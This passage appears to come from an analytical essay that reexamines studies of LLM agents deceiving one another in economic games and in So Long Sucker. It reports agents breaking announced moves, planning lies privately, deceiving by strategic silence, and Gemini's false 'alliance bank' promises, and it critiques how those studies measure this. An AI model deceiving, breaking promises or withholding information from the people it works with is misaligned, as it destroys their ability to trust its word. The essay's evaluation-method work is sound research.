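| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

The average is 56.6%, but a player that simply ignored its announcement would score higher. Three of the games offer two moves, and the assigned announcement is equally often either one, so the player's move would differ from it half the time. The other three offer six moves, so the move would differ five times out of six. The average is

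(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3, or 66.7%.

GPT-5-mini scored exactly this at every group size, with 50% in each two-move game and 83% in each six-move game. It seems to have looked for the best move as if it had announced nothing. Seven of the other eight models kept their word more often than GPT-5-mini, so the announcement influenced them, especially Qwen3-30B. These rates therefore measure how little weight a model gives to an announcement somebody else wrote for it, not how often it would choose to make a false one.

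In a two-move game, a score above 50% means that a player did the opposite of what it announced more often than it would by chance. In El Farol Bar, going out benefits a player only if fewer than half the players go. With three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in all six cases. If the other players kept their word, half of these changes hurt Claude itself.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that most models break promises without saying so. Their counts support this for only four of the nine models, if one combines reasoning that ignores the announcement with reasoning that mentions it but doesn't acknowledge breaking it. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an omission is weak evidence about what the model took into account. Some broken promises may also be mistakes. In one example, Qwen3-30B concluded that it should keep its promise to catch no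 fish, but its recorded move was to catch five.

### Planned before the announcement

A model can choose its own promise in the repeated version of these games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play each game for ten rounds. In each round, the agents privately wrote a plan, took turns announcing a move, and then privately chose their actual move. Afterward, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

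Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent had planned a different move from the one it announced, and impulsive if the announcement matched its plan. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five were the same model, with the share of those deviations that were premeditated in parentheses.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
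|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: players order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: everyone loses unless someone gives up a small gain | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods: players pay into a pot that grows by half, then share it equally | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
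| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Agents had already planned about 79% of all their deviations in private, and more than 90% in the conditions where they broke their word most often. GPT-5.2 is an exception in El Farol Bar. Its premeditation rate there is above 96% according to the paper's introduction, but about a third according to the detailed results.

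The planning prompt may have encouraged this. It had separate questions about what each agent planned to do and what it would say in public, and it referred to the last step as the agent's "actual choice". An agent could easily take this as a hint that its words and actions might differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

Some of the planned deviations had no obvious purpose. In Diner's Dilemma, each of the five players earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single player always earns more by ordering the expensive dish. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in almost every round. They earned an average of 2.99, and their false announcements hurt nobody. In El Farol Bar, they said they would go out and then stayed home. That announcement might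 keep rivals away, which doesn't help a player who intends to stay home. Nearly everyone earned nothing, although two players could have gone and earned 10 each.

GPT-5.2 broke its promises in Diner's Dilemma just as often, but in the opposite direction. Its agents promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. So we can't tell from the rate of broken promises alone whether agents are exploiting each other.

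The rate of broken promises can also fall without behavior improving. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. But its agents still earned about 2 each, so they must have kept ordering the expensive dish and stopped promising to order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 did something similar in Public Goods, where its rate fell from 97% to about 5% while contributions to the pot fell to almost nothing. In the same game, Claude became more honest and more cooperative, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07.

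In Weakest Link, everybody does best if all players make the full effort. Claude always announced that effort and then made it. Cheap-talk theory would predict this honesty because the players' interests coincide.

In mixed groups, some models earned much less than others. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in Diner's Dilemma and announced first, it earned an average of 0.02 while each Claude earned 2.62. Both averages are consistent with the Claudes always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one about 52% of the time. If x is the share of the time Llama orders the cheap dish, Llama earns 2 − 3.8x and each Claude earns 2 + 1.2x.

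Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as binding, while Claude and GPT treat them as non-binding. But when Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had all announced the expensive one, and it rated their trustworthiness at about 1 out of 5. It may simply prefer the cheap dish. Shi and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with the published figures for games between two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, in which the Llamas were ahead by 2.85 points.

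### Deception per message and per opportunity

Agents in those games had to announce something, so they couldn't mislead anyone by keeping quiet. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation where GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources for a settlement and could keep quiet or write to each other freely. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Agents with a shared goal deceived in 28.65% of their messages, competing agents in 21.65%, and agents with a mixture of goals in 19.31%.

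The difference between the first two groups was much larger per opportunity (Cohen's d = 2.22) than per message (d = 0.65). Competing agents stopped talking and hoarded resources, so they sent fewer messages that could be deceptive.

The table shows how this works. The deception rates per message are the published ones, but the numbers of messages and silences are invented.

| | Shared goal | Competing |
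|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to speak | 100 | 100 |
| Messages sent | 90 | 40 |
| Deceptive messages | 26 | 9 |
| Deception per message | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Deception per opportunity | 26% | 9% |
| Silences meant to hide something | 2 | 30 |
| Deceptive messages and silences per opportunity | 28% | 39% |

Agents with a shared goal deceive about 1.3 times as often per message as competing agents, and about three times as often per opportunity. If hiding something by staying silent also counts as deception, the competing agents deceive more often. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might think that competition makes agents slightly more honest.

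The published results suggest that agents often deceive by withholding information. When competing agents deceived, they had planned it in about 80% of those rounds, compared with 19% for agents with a shared goal. Depending on the group, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message because the plan was to withhold something, so a count of false statements would miss them.

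Judging whether a silence is deceptive is harder than checking an announcement against a move. An agent may stay silent because it has nothing useful to say or because it doesn't trust the others. The private plans help, but as evidence they have the same weaknesses here as in the other games.

*Age of LLM* (2026) also compares words with actions, but it starts from the action. It studies a two-player war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does. On turns when a player attacked, its message announced the attack 22% of the time and was placid, for example about the economy, 33% of the time. The player sent no message on 9% of these turns and some other kind of message on the rest. A rate per message would leave out the attacks made without one. Because the two players are opponents, it is debatable whether failing to announce an attack counts as deception.

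### So Long Sucker with and without chat

So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950 in which players capture each other's chips and make alliances that nothing enforces. Only one player can win, so allies must eventually turn on each other. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports 146 games between four models, some with chat and some without. The project is informal evidence, but most of the promise experiments don't include games without chat for comparison. The table shows the share of games each model won, which would be 25% if all four were equally good.

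| Model | Short game, silent | Short game, chat | Long game, silent | Long game, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

In short games, where each player starts with three chips, GPT-OSS won half as often with chat as without it. In long games, where each player starts with seven chips, Gemini won most of the time with or without chat.

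The project's headline result is a "complexity reversal", in which GPT-OSS dominates simple games and Gemini dominates complex ones. Its chart shows Gemini winning 9% of short games and 90% of long ones, both labeled "Talking Mode", but the 9% comes from the silent games. With chat, Gemini won 35% of short games, slightly more than GPT-OSS. The chart therefore compares games that differ in both length and whether players could talk.

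When games with the same chat setting are compared, the lead reverses between short and long games only without chat. In those games, GPT-OSS led in short games and Gemini in long ones. With chat, Gemini was level with GPT-OSS or slightly ahead in short games and far ahead in long ones. A later write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, uses only the figures from games without chat and attributes Gemini's rise from 9% to 70% to manipulation that builds up over a long game. Lies told in chat can't explain a rise that happened without chat, though players can still betray each other through their moves.

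The website doesn't give the number of games in each condition, but the percentages allow a good guess. The short-game figures all match whole numbers of wins out of 43 games. Gemini, for example, would have won 4 silent games and 15 with chat. The medium-length figures fit 20 games per condition, and the long-game figures fit 10. Two sets of 43, 20 and 10 games add up to exactly 146. The raw game data could confirm these counts.

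If the guess is right, the effect of chat in short games is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS lost 35 points, with an interval of about 15 to 55, and Gemini gained 26 points, with an interval of about 9 to 42. In long games, Gemini gained a further 20 points by winning 9 games instead of 7, with an interval of about −14 to 54.

The results of short games may have changed because Gemini lied better, but there are other possible reasons. Chat also lets three weaker players agree to attack the strongest, which would hurt GPT-OSS even if everyone told the truth. Kimi K2's wins rose from 2 to 7, which fits this explanation.

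Gemini made promises that it seems never to have intended to keep. It offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then announced that the bank was closed. But the project's counts of deception are unreliable. One includes phrases such as "look at the board" as gaslighting, although an honest player could easily use them. Another reports nine cases in which GPT-OSS's private thoughts contradicted its public statements, although according to the same page, GPT-OSS never used the tool for private thoughts.

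The project later let people play against three models at a time, and the people won 88.4% of 605 completed games. The write-up concludes that these models' deception works on other models but not on people, yet it attributes the win rate more to the models' choice of targets. When a model captured chips, the victim was another model 86% of the time, compared with 67% for a random choice among two models and one person, so the person could wait while the models weakened each other.

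The players who finished may also have been better than average, since only 605 of the 3,505 sessions in which somebody took a turn reached the end. The write-up argues that losing wasn't why people quit, because the models had already eliminated the person in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But a losing player can quit before being eliminated. The write-up also mentions 507 people who used the chat but doesn't compare their results with those of people who didn't.
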